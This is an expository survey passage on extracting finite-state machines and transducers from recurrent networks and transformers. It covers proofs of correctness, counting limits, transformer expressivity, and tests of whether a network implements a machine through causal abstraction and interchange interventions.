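Most trained networks run on digital computers, where the main disturbance is rounding. Rounding errors are small and don't follow a smooth random distribution, so neither theorem directly limits these networks. The theorems do show that it isn't enough to answer Kolen by saying that noise makes a network a finite machine. That machine may have an enormous number of states, or the noise may destroy the memory it needs.

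### Differentiable finite-state transducers

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) prove that an extracted machine is correct on every valid input, rather than only testing it on examples. Their networks control a head that moves over an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, the network reads the symbol in the current cell, writes a symbol there, and moves the head or stops. The grid holds whatever needs unlimited memory, such as the digits of long numbers, so a finite transducer can be enough for the controller.

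#### The network and its training

The main design, which they call a differentiable finite-state transducer, has three matrices, $A[x]$, $B[x]$ and $C[x]$, for each input symbol $x$. If the activation vector is $h$ when the network reads $x$, the network computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = A[x]\,h, \qquad s = B[x]\,h, \qquad m = C[x]\,h$$

The first product is the next activation vector. The vector $s$ contains a score for each symbol the controller could write, and $m$ contains a score for each possible move. The controller takes the symbol and the move with the highest scores, so the network has the form of a Mealy machine.

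Such a network with $d$ units can implement any machine with $d$ states. Each state becomes a vector with a single 1, and the column of $A[x]$ for each state has its 1 in the row of the next state. For parity, $A[0]$ leaves the two numbers in $h$ unchanged and $A[1]$ swaps them. But training does not force the network to use these vectors. Any invertible change of coordinates gives a network with the same behaviour and different activations, so the states still have to be extracted.

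For each task, Papazov and colleagues wrote an expert controller by hand and recorded what it read, wrote and did at each step. The networks learned to predict these actions without seeing the expert's states. The universal task is to carry out any Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer program, whose rules are written on the grid. The table gives the successful runs, with lengths in digits per number, or in input symbols for the universal task:

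| Task | Expert's states | Parameters | Training traces | Longest in training | Longest tested | Extracted states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 891 | 25 | 3 | 5,000 | 22 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 8,227 | 250 | 3 | 5,000 | 52 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 5,280 | 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 61 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 182 |
| Universal | 15 | 4,335 | 75 | 5 | 500 | 44 |

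The network passed a test only if it matched every one of the expert's actions. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps. The universal network learned from five programs and also passed on five it had never seen. Elman networks and GRUs reached the same lengths on the two binary tasks, so the result doesn't depend on the special design.

For each arithmetic task, only two to five of the nine training schedules reached the maximum length. In binary addition, all nine schedules passed on random numbers of 5,000 digits, but four failed on numbers that repeat a single digit.

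Papazov and colleagues also show that testing can't establish that a controller matches the expert on inputs of every length. They construct controllers with 14 states for binary addition and 38 for binary multiplication that match the expert on every input of the training lengths but stop too early on some longer ones. They also prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such controllers, a length up to which testing is enough. As the second section explained, two finite transducers can be compared exactly if they may receive any input string. On the grid, however, the inputs a controller receives depend on its own earlier actions, and determining which inputs can occur may be as hard as deciding whether a program ever stops.

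#### Merging vectors within a shrinking distance

To extract a machine, Papazov and colleagues let the trained network run on sample inputs and record its activation vectors and actions. They then choose a distance $\varepsilon$ and proceed as follows:

1. Connect any two vectors that are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Each connected group becomes a state. A group can be wider than $\varepsilon$, because vectors can be linked through others between them.
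2. If a state has two different actions for the same symbol, halve $\varepsilon$ and start again.
3. If a state has the same action but several next states for the same symbol, merge those next states and repeat the checks.
4. Stop when every recorded transition is deterministic, and minimise the result.

When a cluster's transitions conflict, this method first tries to merge the clusters they lead to, whereas the method of Ginn and colleagues splits the original cluster. Transitions that never occurred in the sample remain undefined. Minimisation merges two states only if they lack the same transitions, which is one reason the extracted machine for binary addition has 22 states while the expert has 11.

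#### Proving that the machine is correct

The proofs compare the extracted machine with the expert. They divide the expert's work into phases, such as "carry a 1 to the left" or "return to the marker", and list the states of the extracted machine that correspond to each phase. For every symbol that can occur in a phase, both machines must write the same symbol, make the same move, and enter corresponding states. Binary addition has 27 phases and requires 50 such checks, which a program can carry out.

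The checks are enough only if the list includes every situation that can arise, so the proof must also show that the phases cover every addition. It does this by showing that after the expert has processed $k$ digits of the second number, the top row always holds the first number plus the value of those $k$ digits. That sum, together with the positions of the marker and the remaining digits, determines which symbols the head can read next. By induction, the two machines then take the same actions on numbers of any length.

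Eight proofs of this kind cover all five tasks. For the universal task, they imply that the extracted controllers correctly simulate every Turing machine over binary symbols on every non-empty binary input. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues checked them. Their programs verify the finite lists of transitions, but the arguments about coverage and induction rely on human checking.

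#### From the machine back to the network

A proof about the extracted machine does not automatically hold for the network. Kolen accepted that the network's dynamics may not matter to someone who only wants the machine and will discard the network. To apply the proof to the network, Papazov and colleagues must assume graph stability, which means that for some fixed $\varepsilon$ and some finite sample, adding any further valid runs changes nothing in the extracted machine except the names of its states. Under this assumption, the machine already contains every transition the network will ever make, and the two always behave alike.

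No finite sample can prove this assumption, and the evidence for it varies. The machine for binary addition stopped changing at the 4th of 100 sample runs. The machine for decimal multiplication stopped changing only at the 1,870th of 2,000 runs, and 1,645 of the inputs had been chosen to cover the steps of the algorithm. The assumption is also not necessary for exact agreement. The averaging network with $\theta = 1/3$ has an exact three-state machine but fails the assumption, because with enough samples any fixed $\varepsilon$ connects vectors that need different outputs.

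Papazov and colleagues tried a second design in which a softmax turns the initial vector and every column of the matrices into probabilities. A penalty that grows during further training pushes each column towards a single 1. Choosing the largest entry in each column then gives a machine, without any clustering. This worked for the binary tasks and the universal task, with machines of 17, 52 and 28 states, but the networks couldn't fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

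The proof transfers to these networks if the activation vector always stays close to the vector for the machine's current state. Let $\mu$ be the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other when the vector is exactly right. If the sum of the errors in the vector's entries never exceeds $\varepsilon$, and rounding changes each score by at most $\rho$, the correct action still wins as long as

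$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho$$

After the extra training, the largest entry in every column of the two arithmetic networks was above $1 - 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Each step is therefore almost perfect, but errors can accumulate. The simplest bound on the total error grows by up to $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ per step and exceeds 1 after about four million steps, far fewer than the 50 million in the longest addition.

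In exact arithmetic, the assumption can't hold for additions of every length, for the same reason that Gaussian noise erases memory. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so each step mixes a little of every state into every other. During an addition, the controller carries a digit past a row of blank cells, and the row grows with the length of the second number. The vectors for "carrying 0" and "carrying 1" are multiplied by the same matrix at every blank, and the difference between them shrinks towards zero. The assumption can hold for all lengths only if rounding in the computer's arithmetic removes the tiny errors before they build up. Papazov and colleagues tested their networks on long inputs but leave this as an assumption.

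## Networks whose memory does not match a finite machine

The controllers that Papazov and colleagues trained stored long numbers on a grid outside the network, so a small finite machine could describe the controllers. Most networks have no such grid and must hold everything in their activations. Some of them still learn tasks that no finite machine can do. Certain transformers, however, can't do a task that a two-state machine can.

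### Counting without a limit

No finite-state machine accepts exactly the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. Suppose a machine with $k$ states did. The strings a, aa, aaa and so on, up to $k + 1$ a's, outnumber the states, so two of them, $a^i$ and $a^j$, must lead to the same state. From that state the machine has to accept $i$ b's, because $a^i b^i$ is in the language. But then it also accepts $a^j b^i$, which is not in the language.

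This is called the pigeonhole argument, and it works for any $k$. It also applies to nested brackets, where the number of open brackets replaces the number of a's.

### Recurrent networks that count

In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe Elman networks with two hidden units that learned to predict the next symbol in a sequence of such strings. The network cannot predict when the first b will come, but after that it can predict every symbol, including the a that starts the next string.

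One of these networks stores the count as a distance. Each a moves the activation vector towards a fixed point near (0.44, 0.03), and each b moves it away from a different fixed point. Near these points, each a multiplies the distance by about 0.775 and each b multiplies it by about 1.36. The product of these factors is close to 1, so $n$ b's roughly undo the effect of $n$ a's, and the last b moves the vector across the boundary where the output changes.

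The training strings had at most 11 a's. Many networks also correctly predicted strings with 12 and 13 a's, and one correctly predicted strings with 18. A network with a separate state for each training string could not have done this, because it would have had no states for longer strings. With a training method that kept weight changes only if they improved predictions, one network jumped from correctly predicting strings with 42 a's to correctly predicting strings with 49.

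This is still far from unlimited counting. At a rate of 0.775, a starting distance of 1 shrinks to the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.44 after about 68 a's, and rounding then erases the count. Training is also unstable. The weights must be close to the values at which a fixed point switches from attracting to repelling, and Wiles and colleagues report that ordinary gradient training repeatedly found the solution and lost it.

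LSTMs have a better way to count. The update of an LSTM's memory cell and that of a GRU's activation are

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t, \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t)\, h_{t-1} + z_t\, g_t$$

Here $f_t$, $i_t$ and $z_t$ are gates between 0 and 1, and $g_t$ is a candidate value between −1 and 1. If the LSTM gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are both close to 1, the cell value goes up by about 1 when $g_t$ is near 1 and down by about 1 when $g_t$ is near −1. The GRU takes a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so its activation stays in that range.

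Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, concluded that LSTMs with finite precision can count without limit, while GRUs and Elman networks remain finite-state. The LSTM they trained had particular cells dedicated to counting, and the GRU did not. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, trained LSTMs on a counting language with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The best of 15 runs made no errors, but average accuracy was 86.9%, so LSTMs don't always learn to count reliably in training.

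Whether a cell can count without limit depends on what finite precision means. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a cell that repeatedly increases by 1 stops at $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, because adding another 1 gives a sum that rounds back to $2^{24}$. Nowak and colleagues show that a recurrent network whose activations come from a finite set recognises only regular languages. They trace the conflicting claims in the literature to different assumptions about arithmetic.

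The arithmetic also affects which regular languages a network can recognize. One of their examples is the diagonal state-space model, a recurrent network that multiplies each activation by its own factor and then adds a term for the input. If the factors can't be negative, the model can't track parity in floating-point arithmetic. It can with unsigned integers, which wrap around from the largest value to 0, because wrapping around at a power of 2 doesn't change whether a count is odd or even.

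### Why it helps so little that every network is finite

Every network on a real computer is, strictly speaking, a finite machine, but usually one far too large to list, as with the 512-cell LSTM in the second section. Even 50 numbers of 16 bits each allow $2^{800}$ activation vectors, or about $7 \times 10^{240}$. A computer with four gigabytes of memory is likewise a finite machine with $2^{2^{35}}$ states, but Wiles and colleagues point out that it is more useful to describe it as a universal machine that fails on inputs above a certain size. Similarly, they say that a machine with 100 states could describe the network that reached 49, but wouldn't explain why the network could handle longer strings than it was trained on.

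A better reply is that nobody needs unlimited depth, so a machine that is correct up to some limit would be enough. How large that machine is depends on the task:

| Task | Limit | States needed | Bits needed to store the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one type of bracket | depth 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Match two types of bracket | depth 10 | 2,047 | 11 |
| Match two types of bracket | depth 20 | 2,097,151 | 21 |
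| Repeat a word after reading it | 10 letters | at least $26^{10}$ | 48 |

With one type of bracket, the machine only needs to know how many are open. With two types, such as ( and [, it also needs to know their order, because they have to close in reverse. There are $2^d$ possible orders for $d$ open brackets, and $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 1{,}024 = 2{,}047$. No two of these states can merge, since the closing brackets that are right for one are wrong for the other. (An acceptor needs one more state, for strings that already contain an error.)

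For the copying task, the machine needs a separate state for every ten-letter word it could have read, because each word requires a different output. That is about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ states, yet three 16-bit activations can store the word. The machine's table is huge even though the network's memory is small, because the table has a row for every possible content of that memory.

### What extraction produces

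A machine extracted from a network that counts is usually correct only up to some depth. For example, each counterexample let L\* handle brackets one level deeper. If a machine has states for depths 0 to 3 and stays at 3 when it reads a fourth opening bracket, it accepts `(((()))`, which is missing a closing bracket, and rejects `(((())))`, which is balanced.

Testing may not reveal this. If the test strings are $a^n b^n$ and each additional a has a probability of one half, only about one string in 1,000 has more than ten a's, so a machine that is correct up to ten would score 99.9%. The machine's limit may also depend more on how long the researcher ran the extraction than on the network, which has a different limit.

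Comparing the sizes of machines extracted for several depths is more informative, much as Blair and Pollack compared machines from two grids. If each extra level adds one state, the network may be using a counter. If each extra level doubles the number of states, it may be using something like a stack with two symbols.

### Machines with counters and stacks

A counter machine is a finite machine with one or more counters, which are whole numbers that its transitions can increase, decrease and compare with zero. One counter is enough to match brackets of a single type. A pushdown automaton has a stack, a list that it can add to or remove from only at one end. It can match two types of bracket by adding each opening bracket to the stack and removing it when it reads the matching closing bracket. A few rules replace the 2,047-row table and work at any depth.

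Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav treat the LSTM as a variant of a counter machine. Wiles and colleagues describe how recurrent networks with an external stack learned small context-free languages. Since the stack held the unlimited part of the memory, researchers could sometimes extract a finite set of states from the network and combine it with the stack to get a complete pushdown automaton.

But a stack doesn't always match how a network counts. Recurrent networks with three hidden units have learned to predict strings of the form $a^n b^n c^n$. As the b's arrive, the activations count down in one direction and up in another, which prepares the network to count the c's. A pushdown automaton can't recognise this language, because it uses up its record of the a's while checking the b's.

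Richer machines are also harder to compare. The equivalence test for deterministic transducers lists every pair of states that the two machines can reach together. With a counter or a stack, the test must also list the memory's contents, and the list may never end. Equivalence is still decidable for deterministic machines with one stack, but the methods are much more difficult. A machine with two stacks can simulate any computer program by using one stack for each half of a Turing machine's tape, so equivalence is undecidable, for the same reason as in Marzouk and de la Higuera's proof about recurrent networks. A richer machine may give a much shorter description of a network, but there may be no reliable way to compare that description with another.

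### Transformers that can't return to an earlier state

Li and Cotterell proved that under certain restrictions a transformer can do less than a finite machine, even though the transformer's store of vectors grows with the string. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) extended this result from acceptors to transducers and showed how to construct a Mealy machine that gives the same output as the transformer at every position.

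They assume that all numbers come from a fixed finite set, and that the transformer has no positional encodings, which are numbers that tell it where each symbol stands in the string. Each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. They also leave out layer normalisation, a step that rescales activation vectors, and assume that a sum in the attention step overflows once it contains enough positive terms. The construction then works as follows:

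1. Before the first attention step, the vector at each position depends only on the symbol there.
2. Since there are finitely many possible vectors, every earlier position belongs to one of finitely many types. The output of an attention step depends on the current vector and on how many earlier positions there are of each type. Above some number $r$, more positions of the same type make no further difference, because of the overflow.
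3. The current symbol and the answers to a finite list of yes-or-no questions therefore determine the result. One question might be whether there have been at least three earlier positions of a certain type. Each further layer adds questions about types that depend on the earlier answers.
4. Each combination of answers becomes a state. The state and the next symbol determine both the output and the new answers.

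Each question is whether something has already happened, so an answer can change from no to yes but never back. The machine is therefore partially ordered, meaning that it can't return to a state after leaving it. Henry and colleagues relate this property to the cache where a transformer keeps the vectors for earlier positions, because the transformer adds to this cache but never removes anything.

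A simple example is a transformer that outputs 1 once it has read an a and, at any later point, a b:

| Current state | Next state and output on a | Next state and output on b |
|---|---|---|
| No a yet (start) | a seen, 0 | No a yet, 0 |
| a seen | a seen, 0 | a then b seen, 1 |
| a then b seen | a then b seen, 1 | a then b seen, 1 |

Henry and colleagues prove that the minimal machine is also partially ordered, meaning that it never returns to a state it has left. The parity checker returns to Even after every second 1, and the quotation cell's machine returns to Outside after every closing mark, so no transformer that meets the assumptions can match either machine on strings of every length.

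The result depends on using Mealy machines. A transformer can easily output whether the current symbol is an a, and a Mealy machine needs only one state for this. A Moore machine needs two states and switches between them.

Li and Cotterell's experiments fit the theory closely. They trained transformers without positional encodings on the same string lengths as the LSTMs. For each of the five languages that the theory allows, at least one run made no errors. For the others, the best run reached 52.1% on parity, 83.3% on the counting language, and 87.7% on brackets nested at most one deep. The best LSTM run was perfect on all of them. But Henry and colleagues cite evidence that transformers can generalise to longer strings on some tasks outside the class, including brackets with limited depth, so the theory may not give the exact limits of what trained transformers can do.

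A partially ordered machine can still be very large. To detect when all the letters of a 20-letter alphabet have occurred, a machine needs a state for every set of letters it may have read, or $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ states, but it changes state at most 20 times on any string.

Henry and colleagues use this limit on the number of changes to prove that if two such transformers agree on every string up to a certain length $C$, they agree on all strings. A machine that reads a string and reports whether the two transformers have differed yet is also partially ordered. Every symbol in the shortest string that reveals a difference must change this machine's state, because deleting a symbol that didn't would give a shorter string that still reveals the difference. The string's length is therefore at most the largest possible number of state changes. For C-RASP, a more powerful model of transformers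 that can count, Henry and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can compute such a length.

In practice, $C$ is far too large for this test, because it depends on how many different values the numbers can take. Henry and colleagues say that their theory doesn't yet give realistic figures for particular models. Their analysis of training data does suggest how long the strings used for extraction should be. Suppose a machine over two symbols must change state 20 times to reach its last state, and in each state only one symbol causes the change while the other leaves the state as it is. A random string of 20 symbols reaches the last state about once in a million times, while one of 40 symbols reaches it more than half the time.

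Transformers are no longer restricted to partially ordered machines if some attention steps can look back only $W$ positions, as in many current language models. The network can then lose information about earlier symbols, so it can return to an earlier state. Henry and colleagues describe a transformer of this kind with $L$ layers as a cascade, in which a machine that stores the last $L \cdot W$ symbols feeds a partially ordered machine. Even with two layers, a window of four tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the storage machine can hold about $4 \times 10^{37}$ different sequences.

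## Whether the network itself works like the machine

The Mealy machine that Henry and colleagues construct gives the same outputs as a transformer, but the transformer carries no state from one symbol to the next. So a network can match a machine's outputs without computing them the same way. To test how a network computes its outputs, researchers change its activations partway through a run and check whether the later outputs change as they would if the network worked like the machine.

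### Implementation as causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses such changes to define what it takes for a system to implement a computation. It describes both the system and the computation as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A transducer running on a string is a causal model whose variables are the input, state and output at each step, and whose rules are $\delta$ and $\gamma$. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by fixing the third state at Odd whatever the machine has read.

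Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the machine. Let $\tau$ translate the values of the network's variables into values of the machine's variables, and let $\omega$ translate interventions in the same way. The machine is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the machine under it. A homomorphism satisfies a similar equation, with input symbols in place of interventions.

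Geiger and colleagues add that each variable of the machine must have its own set of network variables, and that these sets must not overlap. They allow the network's variables to be recoded with a one-to-one map before the search for these sets. The recoding matters because trained networks spread information over many neurons. In one task, a network receives two pairs of objects and must output yes if both pairs match or neither does. An earlier study found no set of neurons that represented "the first pair matches", but some of the new coordinates did after the layer's activation vectors were rotated.

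The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a source string, records some activations, and copies them into a run on another string, the base. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output the machine predicts.

### An interchange test on a parity network

The parity network in the first section has two units, $u$ and $v$, and its read-out is $u - v$. On the base string 11010, its activation vector after three symbols is (0, 0), and its last two outputs are odd and odd. The table shows what happens if we copy values from a source run at that point:

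| Source string (its state) | Values copied | Vector after the swap | Last two outputs, predicted | Last two outputs, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | (0, 0) | odd, odd | odd, odd |
| 100 (Odd) | u and v | (1, 0) | even, even | even, even |
| 011 (Even) | u and v | (1, 1) | odd, odd | odd, odd |
| 011 (Even) | u only | (1, 0) | odd, odd | even, even |

The swaps of both units could not have failed, because copying a recurrent network's whole activation vector has the same effect as replacing everything read so far with the source string. Any network whose outputs are right on every string therefore passes all such swaps. The same is true of copying a transformer's first-layer vectors at every position so far, which amounts to changing the text. Only swaps that replace less than the whole history can show how the network stores the state.

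The last row is a swap of this kind, and it shows that $u$ alone is not the state. We can rewrite the vector as $d = u - v$ and $e = u + v$, which rotates and rescales it. Copying only $d$ from the source 100 gives the vector (0.5, −0.5). This vector never occurs in a normal run, but the next update depends only on $u - v$, so the last two outputs both become even, as the machine predicts. Copying only $e$ never changes an output. The network therefore implements the parity checker, with $d$ as its state.

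### How a shallow transformer can skip the steps

A transformer that imitated a machine one transition at a time would need about one layer per symbol, because each layer can use only what the layers below have computed. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that far fewer layers are enough. The paper calls a network a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the string length $T$.

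Their general construction treats each symbol as a function from states to states. For parity, 0 means "keep the state" and 1 means "switch it". These functions can be combined in any grouping. On 1101, one layer combines the first two symbols into "keep" and the last two into "switch". The next layer combines these into "switch", so the machine ends in Odd. Each layer doubles the length of the blocks covered, so about $\log_2 T$ layers are enough for any finite automaton on a string of $T$ symbols, or seven layers for 100 symbols.

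Some machines need even fewer layers. One layer is enough for parity, because it can use the counting method from the first section. Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers is also enough for any machine that Krohn and Rhodes's theorem breaks down into counters and resettable memories. These results don't contradict the limits in the previous section, because each construction handles only one string length and the network may get wider for longer strings.

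They also trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, with strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new strings from the same distribution, although training was unstable. On parity, accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from one half, and it was lower for counts of 1s that were rare in training. An LSTM made none of these errors, but a network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd would make exactly these errors. The two-row parity table doesn't record the number of 1s, so it can't be used to predict when the transformer will fail.

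### Two algorithms for the same table

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for such shortcuts inside trained models. The input is a sequence of permutations of three or five objects, and after each permutation the model has to output the objects' current order. A transducer for this task has one state for each possible order, so six for three objects and 120 for five. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on sequences of 100 permutations.

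They compared four possible algorithms. Some use the parity of a permutation, which is whether it takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps to produce it. A linear probe (another name for a linear decoder) should give a different result for each algorithm:

| Algorithm | Method | States that a probe can read after layer $l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | applies one permutation per layer | the first $l$ or so |
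| Parallel | computes all states in a fixed number of layers | none at first, then all |
| Associative | combines blocks that double in length | about the first $2^l$ |
| Parity-associative | computes every parity early, then finds the rest as above | about the first $2^l$, but all parities early on |

To test which activations the model uses, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations of the first $t$ positions at one layer. They measured how far this moved the prediction back towards the original answer. In the associative algorithm, information about the first permutation moves forward in jumps that double in length with each layer, so restoring a short prefix has no effect after the first few layers.

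Every model for which Li and colleagues show full results matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and sometimes only the order of the training data determined which. They found no evidence of the sequential algorithm. In parity-associative models, restoring a prefix at a middle layer could bring back part of the original answer but leave the parity wrong. Some early attention heads in these models attended mainly to odd permutations, and they found no such heads in the associative models.

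As sequences get longer, parity-associative models still predict parity correctly after they start getting the full state wrong, while associative models begin to fail at both at the same length. Associative models also tended to generalise better. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch usually learned the parity-associative one. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

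A single transducer therefore describes both kinds of model on sequences of the training length, but its transitions match neither algorithm. In the associative algorithm, the state after four permutations is used to compute the state after eight, but not the state after five. Overwriting it would therefore leave the next output unchanged, whereas overwriting the transducer's state would change the next output. Li and colleagues caution that the patterns they tested for are necessary for each algorithm but do not prove that a model uses it.

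### Models that write down each state

A transformer can avoid shortcuts if it writes each state in its output before computing the next, a practice called chain of thought. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-2-like models that do this. It used three mathematical groups with 60 elements each: addition modulo 60 ($\mathbb{Z}_{60}$), the even permutations of five objects ($A_5$), and the even permutations of four objects combined with addition modulo 5 ($A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$). The machine for each group has 60 states and 60 input symbols, so its table has 3,600 entries.

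To locate the computation, they replaced one component's activation with its activation on a prompt that has a different answer. The largest effects came from feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. The first feedforward layer mattered at the position of the current input, and the late ones at the position of the last written state.

Zhang and colleagues then assigned neurons in the late layers to states. For each entry of the table, they multiplied a neuron's activation by the amount it adds to the score of the correct next state, and took the 60 entries with the largest products. Each state has 60 entries that lead to it. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 of its 60 entries led there, compared with an average of one if the entries were chosen at random. In the last layer, 90.0% of the neurons met this threshold, compared with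 79.6% in the second-to-last layer and 38.7% in the third-to-last.

These figures may exaggerate the match, because the products already include the correct next state. A neuron that was equally active on all 3,600 entries but raised one state's score more than any other's would match all 60. The activations alone give a better test. Of the last-layer neurons that were most active at a step, 79.7% belonged to the group for the correct next state, but these neurons made up only 25.3% of that group. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses different neurons for the same state at different steps.

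Two further measures compare the sets of neurons, $N_p$ and $N_{p'}$, that are active on two prompts:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}, \qquad \text{distinction} = 1 - \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}$$

Compression applies to prompts that lead to the same state, and distinction to prompts that lead to different ones. If two prompts each activate four neurons and share three, their compression is 3/5. Both measures averaged close to 1 at every step. But the next state is also the model's next output, so the last layers of any accurate model might sort prompts this way, however it computes the answer.

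Changing the written states gives more direct evidence. False states earlier in the text had almost no effect as long as the latest one was right, as expected of a machine with a single current state. When the latest state was false, the model gave the original answer only 1.7% of the time. The machine would never give it, because in these groups a false state always leads to a different answer. However, random guessing among 60 states would also produce the original answer 1.7% of the time, so one would also need to know how often the model gives the state that follows from the false one.

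The training data can change this mechanism. After training on text with false states, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time even when the latest state was false. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that it was recovering the true state from activations at the previous step instead of relying only on the written state. The network also stops matching the machine on longer inputs. A model trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30.

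### Markovian Circuit Tracing

In the studies of permutations and groups, the models learned to output the states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) instead trained transformers on data from a hidden Markov model whose states the transformers never saw. The hidden Markov model moved at random between four states and emitted one of six symbols at each step. Its transition probabilities stayed the same throughout, but the symbols revealed the state clearly in the easy setting, partly in the medium setting and hardly at all in the hard setting.

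He trained five two-layer transformers for each condition until their prediction error was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the lowest possible (a nat is about 1.44 bits). He then sorted the activation vectors into four clusters with k-means, matched the clusters to the true states on one part of the data, and counted transitions between clusters on another. The transition error in the table below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions given by these counts and the source's true probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical.

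Two kinds of intervention followed. The first replaced an activation vector with one from another string, from either the same cluster or a different one. If the clusters act as states, swaps between clusters should change the output more than swaps within the same cluster. The second, state forcing, replaced the activation vector with the centre of a cluster to see how closely the output matched the symbol probabilities of the corresponding hidden state.

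| Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition error, random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Extra change in output from a different-cluster swap | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| Distance from target output, no forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Distance from target output, correct cluster forced | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
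| Distance from target output, wrong cluster forced | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy condition, the clusters recovered the transitions well, but clusters from an untrained network did almost as well. Training clearly improved recovery only in the medium condition. In the hard condition, the clusters were no better than random states, and forcing the wrong cluster worked about as well as forcing the right one. The same pattern appeared with a second set of transition probabilities. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations using only a few active features at a time, did not improve recovery.

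The hard networks failed this test even though their predictions were close to optimal. Even an ideal predictor would guess the current hidden state correctly only 38% of the time in this case, so it has to track a belief about the state, as in the sixth section. Clusters of these beliefs need not follow the source's transition probabilities. The failure is therefore evidence against the source's four-state table as a description of the network, but a machine with more states might still fit.

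Abdullah X also found that a linear regression could recover the ideal predictor's beliefs from untrained networks almost as accurately as from trained ones. This may not hold for the process Shai and colleagues studied, since their fractal became sharper during training. Still, a regression on trained activations alone is weak evidence that a network has learned to track beliefs. All these figures come from small networks, with interventions at one layer. The method also used the true number of states, and the true labels to name the clusters, neither of which would be available for a language model trained on ordinary text.

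### Can a mapping make any machine fit?

If researchers may choose any map from activations to states, they might be able to make almost any machine fit. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised this objection about physical systems in general. A common reply was that the causal relations must match too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that causal tests alone do not solve the problem. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm that solves a network's task, some one-to-one recoding of its activations makes the network pass every interchange test.

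The proof relies on each layer giving every input a different activation vector. Roughly, a flexible map can then recode each vector as two parts: the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input, and a remainder that still identifies the input. An interchange replaces the value and keeps the remainder. If the new value differs from the old one, no input produces that combination. The map can therefore send it to any activation vector that gives the output the algorithm predicts, so the network passes because the map contains the algorithm's answers.

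The theorem also assumes that the algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers. A transducer computes its states one after another, so running it on a string of 100 symbols would take about 100 layers. The theorem therefore does not cover the step-by-step machine when a shallow transformer processes long strings, but it could still apply to short strings or a single transition.

Sutter and colleagues searched for maps by gradient descent and tested them on new examples. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models perfectly. It also matched small trained models that never learned the task, though less accurately. On the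 task with two pairs of objects, the most complex maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy with random networks.

When only rotations were allowed as maps, the results depended much more on the network. In the largest Pythia model tested, rotations came close to a perfect match only after training, and the match improved as the model's accuracy did. Limiting researchers to linear maps therefore removes many of the spurious matches, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, so researchers who use only linear maps could also miss a machine that a network implements.

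Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps connect causally unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the proposed variable. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were too limited for some tasks, but adding other linear maps made spurious pathways more likely. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector.

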